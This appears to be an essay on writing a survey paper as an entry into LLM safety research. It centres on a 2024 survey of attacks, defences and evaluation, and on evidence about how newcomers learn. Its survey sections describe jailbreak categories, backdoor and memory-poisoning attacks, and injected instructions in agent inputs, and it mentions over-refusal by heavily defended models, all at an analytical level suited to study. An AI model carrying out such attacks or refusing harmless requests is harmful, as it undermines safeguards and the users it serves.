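# Writing a survey paper as a way into LLM safety research

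## What did the 2024 survey of LLM conversation safety do?

A survey paper, or review article, organises and discusses research that other people have published. Unlike original work, it contains no new method, experiment, dataset or theorem. Surveys exist in every science, mostly so that readers can understand a field without first reading several hundred papers. Some people also write one to learn a field they have recently entered, including research on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a compact example from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, surveyed one part of that research: how to keep a chat model's replies free of harmful content.

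### Kinds of review

Reviews differ above all in how their writers choose what to read. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* (Myung, 2023) describes a narrative review as an expert's subjective overview of literature the expert picked without documented criteria. In a systematic review, the writers state a question, a search procedure and rules for which studies count, then appraise every study that meets those rules. The method is central to medicine, and Myung gives an example of why. For decades paediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. A 2005 review of 40 observational studies found that the evidence against this advice existed by 1970. Its authors estimated that a systematic review then might have prevented at least 50,000 infant deaths in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

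Like a systematic review, a mapping study has a search and inclusion rules, but it covers a broader topic. The reviewers find and classify all the research on that topic, usually without judging the quality of each study. This makes mapping studies of little use to practitioners. *Using mapping studies as the basis for further research*, a case study from software engineering, describes their value to researchers, who can see which sub-topics have enough studies for a full systematic review and which need more. Petersen, Feldt and colleagues set out the steps in *Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering*. The reviewers search, screen out what is off topic, read abstracts for keywords, cluster the keywords into categories and sort each paper into the resulting scheme, merging and splitting categories as they go. They then count the papers in each category, and a category with few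 papers may be a gap in the research. Narrative surveys also use such classification schemes, called taxonomies.

### What Dong and colleagues covered

Dong and colleagues posted their survey on 14 February 2024 as a preprint, which does not need to pass peer review before going online, and revised it twice in March. It appeared in June on pages 6734 to 6747 of the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

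They justify the survey by arguing that earlier ones dealt either with the social impact of unsafe models or with some subset of methods, and lacked an overview that joined the different aspects of conversation safety. The seven works they cite for this are a loose group. One of them, a 2020 paper on GPT-3 and radicalisation, appears again later in the survey as an example of an attack. So they are making a fairly modest claim about combining attacks, defences and evaluation in one place.

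Dong and colleagues first divide attacks by when the attacker acts. Inference-time attacks leave the model unchanged and work through the text sent to it. The survey divides these into red-team attacks, which are plain harmful requests from people or another model; template-based attacks, which put any such request into a reusable form of words; and neural prompt-to-prompt attacks, in which a second model rewrites each request individually. Training-time attacks change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They include backdoor attacks, in which the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

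These categories are connected. The other inference-time attacks build on red-team requests, which is why Dong and colleagues draw the whole scheme as a pipeline. Emulated disalignment, a method that four of the survey's five authors worked on, runs at inference time, but they classify it under training because it imitates the effect of harmful fine-tuning. Two groups in 2023 gave their methods practically the same name, AutoDAN, but the survey places one among searches over individual tokens and the other among searches for natural-language templates.

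The survey groups defences into three nested layers, which a developer can use together. The innermost is safety alignment, further training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. It includes fine-tuning on good example answers and methods that learn from people's rankings of answers, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The middle layer, inference guidance, steers the model while it generates, without changing its weights, either through a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) or by adjusting which token comes next. The outermost layer filters inputs and outputs. Some filters apply a fixed rule, such as rejecting input that looks statistically unlike ordinary language, and others are trained classifiers or LLMs.

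The survey covers two parts of evaluation, datasets and metrics. Its one table lists 13 public safety datasets by size, topic, format and language, from TruthfulQA with 817 items to ToxiGen with 137,405. Dong and colleagues do not total the columns, but counting the entries shows that 12 of the 13 datasets cover toxicity, five discrimination, three misinformation and two privacy. Only two include Chinese alongside English. In a mapping study, topics and languages with few datasets would be possible research gaps. These counts should be read with some caution because the table's "toxicity" category includes hacking and crime, and even a benchmark for coding security is counted as a toxicity dataset.

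The authors also put a list on GitHub that sorts the studies they mention by the same taxonomy. The survey ends with three open problems. First, attacks follow a small number of patterns, so developers can patch against them after the fact. Second, heavily defended models refuse harmless questions. Third, researchers have no common standard for evaluation, which makes it hard to compare techniques or identify the state of the art.

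### One hundred replies, two success rates

The evaluation problem is the easiest one to see when comparing papers. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the scorer judges that a model produced harmful output. Dong and colleagues list several ways to score. People can read the replies or compare them with reference answers, a program can look for refusal phrases and count a success when it finds none, an LLM such as GPT-4 can act as judge, or a toxicity classifier can decide.

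In an invented example, a researcher runs an attack on a chat model with 100 harmful requests and keeps the replies. Forty are ordinary refusals, and twenty-five give a real answer. Thirty contain no phrase from the refusal list but are still useless, because they repeat the request, change the subject, or decline in words that aren't on the list. The last five open with an apology and then answer anyway. The researcher scores the replies once with the keyword rule and once with a model as judge, which checks whether each reply answers the request.

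| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase (keyword rule: success) | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Refusal phrase present (keyword rule: failure) | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The keyword rule gives an attack success rate of 55% and the judge gives 30%, from the same replies. If one paper reported the 55% for its attack and another reported the 30% for a rival attack, someone who read them a week apart would think the first attack was nearly twice as strong. Filling in a survey table would show that the two rates aren't comparable, because how each paper scored success has to be written down in neighbouring cells.

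It does not follow that the judge is right. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic for how a scorer's mistakes carry over into the rate. Let α be the true share of successes, TPR the share of true successes that the scorer catches, and FPR the share of true failures that it wrongly passes. Then, on average,

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

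If experts agreed with the judge on all 100 replies, α would be 0.30. The keyword rule correctly counts 25 of the 30 successes but also counts 30 of the 70 failures as successes, giving a keyword rate of 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. A second model could have the same α but failed replies that nearly always contain a listed phrase, so that the rule counts only 5 of the 70 failures as successes. Its keyword rate would be 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The first model would therefore look almost twice as unsafe as the second, although they are equally unsafe.

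Real gaps can be far wider than the invented one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each. Attacks that use languages with little training data succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) under an LLM judge. In 31 of one model's 50 final replies, the model had only translated the request back into English. Across all eight attacks, the average success rate was 68.3% under keyword matching and 26.8% under the judge. Which scorer is more lenient can also vary. For another attack, the judge counted 56 successes out of 150 where a trained classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone cannot show which scorer is wrong. That takes independent labels for the individual replies.

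The number of tries also affects an attack's score. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The experimenters had picked the best of 392 replies to each request for the first attack, but had taken only one reply for the second. A request that gets through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 independent tries.

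Dong and colleagues make a narrower complaint, that results shift with the version of GPT that does the judging and with the prompt it receives. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated scorers in current use with human labels and found that they still use different definitions of success. The best of them, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of replies in a dataset that its makers had not built. On the same dataset, about a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. Scoring has improved a good deal since keyword lists, but readers still have to check which scorer produced a number.

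### How papers got into the survey

Dong and colleagues' overview is a narrative review by Myung's definitions, with a careful taxonomy. They call it "systematic and comprehensive", but they name no databases, search terms or cut-off date, and give no rule for including or excluding papers.

That leaves a reader unable to tell whether the 13 datasets were all the public ones in early 2024 or just the ones the authors knew, and whether the authors dropped papers that fitted no category. If only two datasets cover privacy, the field may have neglected privacy, or the authors may not have looked for it, and the paper gives no way to tell which. The survey is good evidence that the methods it lists exist, but someone looking for a research gap needs to know what doesn't exist, and the survey is weak evidence of that.

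A later survey, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), gives the kind of information missing from the 2024 survey. It names four databases and the search terms, and reports how the papers were narrowed down. Removing duplicates cut 1,634 records to 1,121, screening titles and abstracts cut them to 313, and reading the full papers left 116. These details don't make the selection neutral, but they let readers see Chu's choices and argue with them. Chu sorted all the papers alone, admitted 26 recent preprints under an exception for under-studied areas, and concedes that the search terms miss work that doesn't use the word "agent".

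### What the 2024 scope leaves out

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on conversation limits the survey. That focus was reasonable in 2024, but by 2026 much of the safety problem lies in agents, systems in which an LLM plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three differences from chatbots: agents hold delegated authority, they keep memories and partial plans between steps, and they deal with untrusted environments. An agent's harmful output may therefore be a bank transaction or a shell command, whereas the 2024 survey considered only harmful replies.

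In the 2024 taxonomy, an attacker either writes to the model or tampers with its training. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an outsider who never contacts the agent but plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will later read. They rate agents along seven design dimensions, including tools, memory and access to sensitive data. An agent with the lowest setting on each (no tools, no memory, no outside data, text replies only) is roughly the chat model that Dong and colleagues had in mind. The 2024 survey does cite a paper on the safety of LLM-based agents, *Evil Geniuses*, but classes it with the prompt-to-prompt attacks because the taxonomy has no separate category for agents.

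An attacker can also corrupt an agent's long-term memory in one session and see the effect weeks later in an unrelated one. A success rate computed reply by reply does not capture this, and Chu found no benchmark, among those surveyed, that tests for such delayed attacks. The newer surveys do not replace the older one. Chu excludes LLM safety papers that have no agentic context, and Kim and colleagues removed work on standalone models by hand, so most of what Dong and colleagues sorted in 2024 falls outside both.

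## Did the survey come before its authors' original work?

Zhichen Dong and Zhanhui Zhou, who contributed equally to the survey, had both done original work before they posted it on 14 February 2024. Zhou had already developed a method for training language models. The survey is Dong's first known paper on language models, but Dong had already written about mathematical optimisation.

### The record up to February 2024

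The publication index csauthors, on its page *Zhichen Dong*, lists seven papers from 2024 and 2025, one of them twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. Two are from ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, and deal with mixed integer programming. This is the problem of finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, as in scheduling or production planning. Both papers give a username for Dong that also appears in the address of the survey's GitHub list, so they are unlikely to be the work of a namesake.

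In *L2P-MIP*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied the step in which a solver simplifies a problem before searching for the answer. One popular solver has 14 simplification routines with three settings each, and uses the same defaults for every problem. Liu and colleagues ran a slow search for good settings on each training problem, then trained a neural network to predict such settings for new problems in under half a second. This cut the average solving time from 31.0 to 20.2 seconds on one dataset of medium difficulty, but made no difference on two easy datasets. The other paper, *Towards Imitation Learning to Branch for MIP* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), is about how a program can learn by imitation which way to split a problem into smaller ones during the search. Both papers are original work, though neither is about chatbots.

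The index lists both papers and the survey under 2024, so the publication year doesn't show which came first. ICLR allowed no changes to a paper's authors after 23 September 2023 and took full papers until 28 September, four and a half months before the survey went online. The IEEE Information Theory Society's *The Twelfth International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR)*, a call for papers, gives 15 January 2024 as the planned date for final decisions. Dong was therefore an author of two submitted papers by autumn 2023, and probably knew by mid-January that ICLR had accepted them.

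Zhou had published original work before the survey. The earliest entry on dblp's bibliography page *Zhanhui Zhou* is a 2022 paper on a programming tool, presented at a conference on user interfaces. In October 2023 Zhou and seven co-authors posted MODPO, a method for training a language model towards several objectives at once when people disagree about what they want from it. According to its abstract, on the ACL Anthology's page *Zhanhui Zhou*, MODPO matched or beat existing methods in tests on safety alignment and long-form question answering, using a third of the computation. The survey cites MODPO. Zhou therefore already had a method in the field before surveying it, and hardly needed the survey as a way in.

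### The papers that followed

*Emulated Disalignment* appeared as a preprint later in February 2024, with Zhou as first author and Dong as third. It warns that attackers can use the safety training of openly released language models to produce harmful output. According to Zhou's CV (2025), it won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, given to fewer than 1% of submissions.

The survey already cites *Emulated Disalignment*. The citation could have been added in the March revisions, but the two projects must have overlapped, because a team does not normally start a paper with experiments on four model families after posting a survey and finish it by the end of the same month. Zhou was busy that February, when dblp lists four preprints, including a benchmark for mathematical reasoning and another for multi-turn conversations.

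*Weak-to-Strong Search*, which uses small models to steer a large one, followed in May and appeared at NeurIPS 2024. Dong next shared first authorship on *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, a preprint in February 2025 and an ICML paper that July. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to reason better, came out in October 2025. The table gives each author's position on the papers that help show whether the survey came first. It leaves out several that Zhou wrote without Dong after the survey.

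| First posted or submitted | Paper | Dong | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Programming tool | not an author | 1st |
| September 2023 | *L2P-MIP* | 2nd | not an author |
| September 2023 | *Towards Imitation Learning to Branch for MIP* | 7th | not an author |
| October 2023 | MODPO | not an author | 1st |
| 14 February 2024 | The survey | 1st, equal | 2nd, equal |
| February 2024 | *Emulated Disalignment* | 3rd | 1st |
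| May 2024 | *Weak-to-Strong Search* | 4th | 1st |
| February 2025 | *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* | 1st, equal | 2nd, equal |
| October 2025 | *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* | 2nd | not an author |

The Dong column does look like a newcomer's progress. Dong led a survey in a new field, then helped with two papers that Zhou led, and a year after the survey was joint first author of *Emergent Response Planning*, an original work on language models. If the survey helped either of them get started, it was Dong, and that paper is the place to look for its influence.

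### What "Emergent Response Planning" tested

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their basic training rewards them only for predicting the next one. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model nevertheless holds information about its whole answer before it starts writing.

They looked for it with probes. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. A probe is a small separate network trained to predict something from those numbers. Dong and Zhou's team recorded the numbers at the end of the prompt, let the model write its answer, and labelled the answer for a property such as its length. They trained probes on 60% of these pairs and kept 20% for validation and 20% for testing. If a probe can predict the property of an unseen answer from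 the prompt's representation, the representation contained that information before the model wrote its first word.

The team tried this on eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four of them tuned to follow instructions and four untuned base versions. There were six tasks:

- the length of the answer in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which of four animals would enter a story
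- which of five options the model would pick after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be correct
- whether it would correctly agree or disagree with a factual claim

The classes were balanced, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time on the animals, 20% on the five options and 50% on each of the last two tasks. The probes did better than guessing on all four, for both tuned and base models. For length and number of steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the real values in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another lost accuracy but still beat the baseline. The probes could also be very small, as performance levelled off at around 8 hidden units for the two correctness tasks, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for the animals and options.

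Dong and colleagues then extended the length and animal tasks to ten tuned models from four families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models gave better predictions within a family, but size did not predict the results across families. When the researchers asked models to estimate their own answer's length or name the animal in advance, the base models performed at about chance or worse. Tuned models were only slightly better, and the probes were far more accurate than both.

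It is less clear whether all this amounts to planning. If a probe can tell that a model is about to answer in French, it can predict "oui" or "non" over "yes" or "no" even if the model hasn't planned anything. To guard against this shortcut, the team used prompts that asked for an explanation before the choice and threw out stories that named the animal in the first two words. But a probe could also be picking up information about the question. Some questions tend to get long replies, and a probe that predicts whether the model will be right may only be detecting that the question is hard. The researchers point out that probes for length and steps did poorly on the early layers, so the model has to compute the information and doesn't just read it off the words. That is a fair point, but a model could also compute an estimate of difficulty without planning a reply. The researchers leave open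 whether these representations influence what the model goes on to write. Testing that would take experiments that alter the representations.

### Looking for the survey's influence

*Emergent Response Planning* addresses none of the survey's three open problems (narrow attacks, needless refusals and inconsistent evaluation). None of its 12 datasets is among the survey's 13 safety datasets. It cites *Weak-to-Strong Search* but not the survey. It briefly mentions safety as a possible application, since a probe might check a reply against safety guidelines before the model writes it. Such a check would fit the survey's outer layer of defence, the filters, but the team did not test it on harmful requests.

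In a statement of author contributions, Dong and colleagues write that Zhou, the co-author who had been publishing on language models since before the survey, "first pitched the research idea" to Dong. Dong gave early input, proposed and ran the experimental tasks, and helped write every section. Reading for the survey may have helped Dong judge the idea or design the tests, but the paper contains no evidence that it did.

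*Emulated Disalignment* is a better match for one of the gaps listed in the survey, the need for more varied attacks, because it introduced a new kind. But either work could have influenced the other. Two people working on an unusual attack might well notice, while writing a survey, that most other attacks look alike.

The authors also did not claim to have written the survey to learn the field. Their stated aims, to give readers a structured summary and encourage further research, concern the survey's value to others. Zhou's later CV lists six selected publications, from the 2022 programming tool to a NeurIPS 2025 paper, but not the survey. A one-page CV favours original work, so the omission is weak evidence about what Zhou learned from the survey, but it suggests that Zhou no longer counts it among the papers worth showing.

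Dong did keep working with some of the same people. Zhou and Chao Yang, another of the survey's authors, are on all three of Dong's next papers. Dong may have started working with them through the survey, or may have joined the group first and received the survey as a first task. For *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Dong worked again with Junchi Yan, a co-author of both ICLR papers from before the survey.

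That last paper is closely related to planning. Li and colleagues used a model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token as it writes the next, to find the tokens that later reasoning depends on most. On 70 maths problems, they swapped tokens at influential and uninfluential positions and let the model continue. In 87% of trials, the swap at the influential position changed the rest of the solution more. They then gave such tokens more weight in training, which improved results on reasoning tasks. This work plausibly follows from the 2025 planning paper, but it is further from the survey's subject because it aims to improve reasoning and doesn't address harmful replies.

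### What careers can and cannot show

This history rules out the simple story that two people surveyed a field and only then began original research. The survey may have helped Dong a good deal, or it may have made no difference. Dong already had two papers at a leading conference and had joined a laboratory group that was producing papers quickly. Someone in that position could quite possibly have moved into language models without writing a survey, but we can't know how Dong would have done by starting with an experiment instead.

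More success stories would not solve this, because unsuccessful cases are harder to find. As a made-up example, suppose 100 newcomers start with a survey and 100 start with experiments, and 30 in each group later publish original work in the field. Starting with a survey made no difference to their chances. Yet someone looking for researchers whose early survey was followed by original papers will find 30 encouraging examples and can easily miss the other 70 survey writers, who published nothing further that would draw attention to them.

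For a fairer count, one could take every LLM safety survey posted in a given year, note which lead authors had already published original work, and follow all of them for three years. This would include the missing 70 and avoid counting people like Zhou as newcomers. It still would not show the effect of writing a survey, because people who choose to write one, or whose supervisors suggest it, may differ from those who start with experiments. Estimating that effect would also require following newcomers with similar experience and supervision who started with experiments.

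## Does mapping a field teach a newcomer more than starting experiments?

The most direct evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers have asked students what they got out of mapping a field. Nearly all of the students valued it, but nobody followed a comparable group who went straight to experiments. The evidence is therefore more useful for learning what mapping teaches and how long it takes than for judging whether students could have used those months better.

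### Three doctoral students and their maps

Kitchenham, Brereton and Budgen, in *The Educational Value of Mapping Studies of Software Engineering Literature* (2010), gave a questionnaire to three doctoral students, three undergraduates and their shared supervisor. None of the students had done a mapping study before. The doctoral students used theirs as the literature review their department requires at the end of the first year. The undergraduates did theirs as coursework meant to take 50 hours.

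All three doctoral students called a mapping study a good way to start and said it had given them a broad view of their topic. The undergraduates liked it too, but had more reservations. One found the work so absorbing that it interfered with revision for other modules, and thought their exam marks had probably suffered. Another later found the same skills useful in a physics project.

The doctoral maps took very different amounts of time and affected the research plans in different ways:

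| Topic | Elapsed time | Effect on the PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Software architecture | 5 months | Student and supervisor lost confidence in the original goal and changed it |
| Web service composition | 7 months | Student kept the topic but decided to compare approaches by simulation |
| Object-oriented design patterns | 13.5 months | They agreed the rest of the plan easily, but the first-year assessment came about a year late |

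The longest of these grew during the work. The student's search terms returned many irrelevant papers, and the student then also searched the major journals by hand, followed up the references in the papers that qualified, and later included observational papers as well as experiments. The examiners thought the review was outstanding, and it became a substantial part of the thesis. In hindsight, Kitchenham and colleagues would have handed in interim results for the assessment. They knew that mapping studies can take up too much of a student's time, and had told the undergraduates to log their hours and cut the search short if necessary.

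The researchers acknowledge the weaknesses of their evidence. They studied only six students, all with the same supervisor. They also favour the method, and two years earlier Budgen, Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Using Mapping Studies in Software Engineering*, had already called such studies a useful preliminary step for a PhD. The students sent their answers to Budgen, who was both their supervisor and one of the paper's authors. To reduce bias, the team included every student who did a mapping study under Budgen between 2007 and 2009, printed the answers in full and kept Budgen out of the analysis. These steps address cherry-picking but not politeness, since a student who has just spent a year on something the supervisor believes in is unlikely to call it a waste. The questionnaire also recorded only what students thought they had learned.

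Barros-Justo, Martínez-Araujo and colleagues (2019), in *Educational value of Systematic Mapping Studies*, repeated the study at a Spanish university and confirmed all but two of the original results. They think slight differences in context may explain the two exceptions. Their students also gained research skills and a broad understanding of an area, so the favourable answers don't depend on one enthusiastic supervisor. But like the original study, theirs did not compare these students with others who started differently.

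A larger survey, *Secondary Studies in the Academic Context* (Felizardo, de Souza and colleagues, 2020), reached 391 software engineering researchers who had published systematic reviews or mapping studies, and 64 replied. Of these, 89% named an overview of the literature as a main benefit, and 66% named help in finding research opportunities. The most common complaint, from 59%, was how long the work takes. A lack of knowledge of the subject was a problem for 42%, which is a difficulty for anyone writing a review to gain that knowledge. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because the survey left out people who gave up before publishing a review.

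### From a map to a research project

A newcomer who wants to do original work needs a map of the field to lead to a project, as well as to give a broad view. Felizardo and colleagues collected 28 earlier papers on students and reviews, and classed only one as being about how a review's findings had guided a real project. That project used mapping as it is supposed to be used, with each step narrowing the next. Souza and colleagues first mapped research on how software testers store and share what they know. They found little of it, and even less that used ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts and how they relate. They did a systematic review of that narrower topic, then surveyed practitioners with questions based partly on the map.

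In 2011, Kitchenham and colleagues looked for more cases like this. *Using mapping studies as the basis for further research* examines five studies that each built on an earlier map, and checks the findings against the experience of two outside researchers. They counted 11 benefits and nine problems. Maps saved time and gave later work a baseline, but only if the original search was complete and rigorous. They found no case of a map being used by an independent group. With so few cases, that is weak evidence about how often strangers reuse maps, but it fits the idea that most of the benefit goes to the people who make them.

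Newcomers' maps may also be less reliable. Felizardo and colleagues summarise a paper by Ribeiro and colleagues in which similar teams of master's and doctoral students followed similar protocols for the same question but reached different answers, partly because they were inexperienced with the topic and the method. By contrast, MacDonell and colleagues found that two independent reviews by experts in the field were much alike. An empty category in a beginner's map is therefore especially weak evidence of a gap, and a newcomer should ask someone who knows the field before starting a project based on it.

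### Was the changed topic a cost or a benefit?

The software architecture student spent five months mapping the field and then had to change the goal of the thesis. This may have been bad luck, or it may have spared the student a worse setback, depending on how they would otherwise have learned that the goal had to change.

Suppose that a map takes *m* months and always exposes a bad topic, and that without one a student would work on a bad topic for *T* months before noticing. If the chance of a bad topic is *p*, skipping the map wastes *pT* months on average. The map then saves time if

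*pT* > *m*.

If a map takes five months and a bad topic wastes a year, the chance of a bad topic has to be above 5/12, or about 42%, for the map to save time. If a two-week trial would have exposed the problem, the time lost, *T*, is only half a month, and the map can't save time however likely the topic is to be bad. This calculation leaves out other benefits of a map, such as a thesis chapter. It also assumes that a map catches every bad topic, which is not true. The supervisor's reason for the change was that the results in the literature were too diffuse to support a PhD, but an experiment on the original topic might still have worked.

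The change was probably good for a doctoral student with years of work ahead. Software engineering experiments often need programmers as subjects or access to a company's projects, so a bad choice can take a long time to discover. Much LLM safety research is quicker, and a newcomer could try a small version of Nguyen and colleagues' test of jailbreak scoring within days.

### The case for starting with experiments

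Neel Nanda, who researches mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), gives newcomers nearly the opposite advice. As of September 2025, Nanda recommends spending at most one month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and then moving to more ambitious work in sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda advises switching to something else after each sprint unless the project looks really promising. Nanda says a common mistake, particularly among academic types, is to spend months reading before writing any code.

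The argument is mostly about feedback. A beginner who runs an experiment can find out the same afternoon that a guess was wrong, and the failure shows what to read next. Reading without a project gives much less direction. Nanda also warns that interpretability has fads, in which many people take up a method for a year or so, run into its limits and move on. Newcomers who catch up through the literature may not notice this, which is a problem for mapping because a category with 60 papers looks active even if the people who wrote them have lost interest.

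One of Nanda's exercises for the first month still uses a survey, a review of interpretability methods by Ferrando and colleagues. The learner writes an explanation of each core technique, gives it to an LLM together with the survey, and revises it until the LLM finds no more mistakes. The survey serves as a textbook, so the newcomer doesn't have to write their own survey. Nanda also expects more reading later on, because a researcher who doesn't know the usual baselines will struggle to convince anyone, and newcomers often repeat existing work.

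The two time budgets are not quite comparable, because Nanda's month is full-time, about 200 hours, while Kitchenham and colleagues counted calendar months in which the students also did other things. Still, the gap is large. Someone who followed Nanda's plan full-time for five months, as long as the shortest doctoral map took, would finish the basics and the small projects in about two months and have time left for six to thirteen sprints. Most of those would probably fail, but the newcomer would have learned to run experiments, which mapping a field does not teach.

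Nanda's advice deserves weight because he has supervised many newcomers, but it is one mentor's opinion, which he openly labels as biased, and it also lacks a control group. It suits a field where experiments are quick and inexpensive. Someone who wants to study how people use chatbots over several months, or how a choice made early in training affects a very large model, may get only one attempt. Spending a few weeks finding out what others have tried is then worthwhile, because it reduces the risk of wasting that attempt.

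Having a mentor matters for both approaches. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about lacking the judgement to pick good problems, because they can borrow an idea from a mentor or extend an existing paper. Dong, for example, got the idea for *Emergent Response Planning* from Zhou. Surveys call for guidance too, though a newcomer without a mentor might hope to find an idea by writing one. Kitchenham's students chose their topics with their supervisor, and Felizardo and colleagues consider an experienced supervisor essential for avoiding bias in a student's review. Without a supervisor, it is hard to tell whether other researchers have overlooked a gap or don't think it is worth filling.

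Education researchers have debated a related question. Boote and Beile argued in 2005 that doctoral students need to review the literature thoroughly and critically before they can do good research. Maxwell replied in 2006 that a review done to prepare for research should be judged by its relevance to the project, and that covering a whole field is a different task. Nanda's advice is close to Maxwell's position. A mapping study doesn't fit either position well. It covers far more than one project needs, but it usually doesn't assess the quality of each study, so it leaves out much of the critical work that Boote and Beile wanted students to do. A narrative survey can include that work.

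### When an AI writes the synthesis

A newcomer can now ask an AI for a survey instead of writing one. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), researchers asked three AI tools to synthesize the same 102 articles. The results were mostly accurate, but both reviewers found little insight in them. The researchers also argue that outsourcing parts of a review does doctoral students "a huge disservice", because students are supposed to learn the context of their research. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) similarly argues that reading a review is not like having read the papers. Both claims are plausible, but they are opinions about learning, which other researchers have tested.

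*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven experiments that Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran with more than 10,000 participants in total. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) gives details of several of them. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. Some read up on it with ChatGPT and others with Google, and then everyone wrote the friend some advice. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning, felt that they had learned less, and wrote shorter, more generic advice. In a later experiment, readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found advice based on AI summaries less helpful.

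Melumad and Yun tested whether Google users did better only because they saw more varied facts. They gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a set of linked web pages or as a single summary, and the summary group still did worse. Adding live links to AI summaries didn't help much, because people who already had a summary had little motivation to open the sources.

The advice people write is an imperfect measure of what they know, because it also depends on how hard they try. Hedrih points out that the participants were paid the same however good their advice was. A researcher who has to defend a survey to reviewers has more reason to try hard.

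In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran an experiment that looks more like writing a small survey, and got a different result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Only some of the students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and a second test and essay a week later. The students' payment depended partly on how well they did.

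On the first test, the group with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3%. A week later, it scored 3.9 points above the other group's 50.0%. It also wrote better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI. Students with AI had spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. This slightly weakens the idea that people learn a field by writing about it, because some of the writing time might be better spent finding and reading sources.

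How the students used the AI seems to have mattered. Most users asked it to explain things, and they still had an advantage a week later. Those who mainly had it write the essay for them handed in better essays at first, but their advantage was gone when they had to write alone. However, this group had only about seven people, if half of the 211 students were allowed to use AI. About 70% of those allowed to use it did, and 9% of those users were in this group. Its members had also chosen to use AI that way, and may have been less interested from the start.

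A randomised trial of AI tutors in high-school mathematics provides firmer evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises it alongside several other experiments. Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 students and gave one group a plain GPT-4 tutor, which raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. Another group had a version that offered hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and their exam scores showed no detectable drop. Fan thinks the results across this literature depend on how much of the thinking learners do themselves, but considers this unproven because no experimenter has directly controlled it.

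These experiments also took much less time than writing a survey does. The longest delay before a test among those described here was 45 days, in Barcaui's study of 120 people. Participants who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. None of the experiments followed people through months of reading to see whether they then produced original research.

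Starting with experiments does not avoid the problem, because an AI can also write the code. Fan describes another study, by Shen and Tamkin, in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. The lower scores were mostly among people who handed the work to the AI, while those who stayed engaged with the work learned about as much as they would have without AI. Nanda encourages newcomers to use LLMs heavily for code, but expects them to be able to explain each core technique correctly themselves.

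## Are such surveys worth publishing?

Newcomers learn from writing a survey whether or not anyone else reads it, so the case for publishing one depends on what it does for other people. A good survey can save them weeks of reading and point out connections between groups of researchers who seldom cite each other. It can also change which papers readers read and cite next.

### How reviews change what people read

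McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, looked for this effect by studying how an article's citations change after a review cites it. They used about 5.9 million articles from 1,155 journals, published between 1990 and 2016. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because citations tend to peak about five years after publication and then fall anyway. They therefore modeled the rise and fall of each article's citations separately and looked for a break after a review. They also accounted for the journal's standing and for how often other papers cited the article alongside reviewed work, which roughly indicates how likely a review was to include it.

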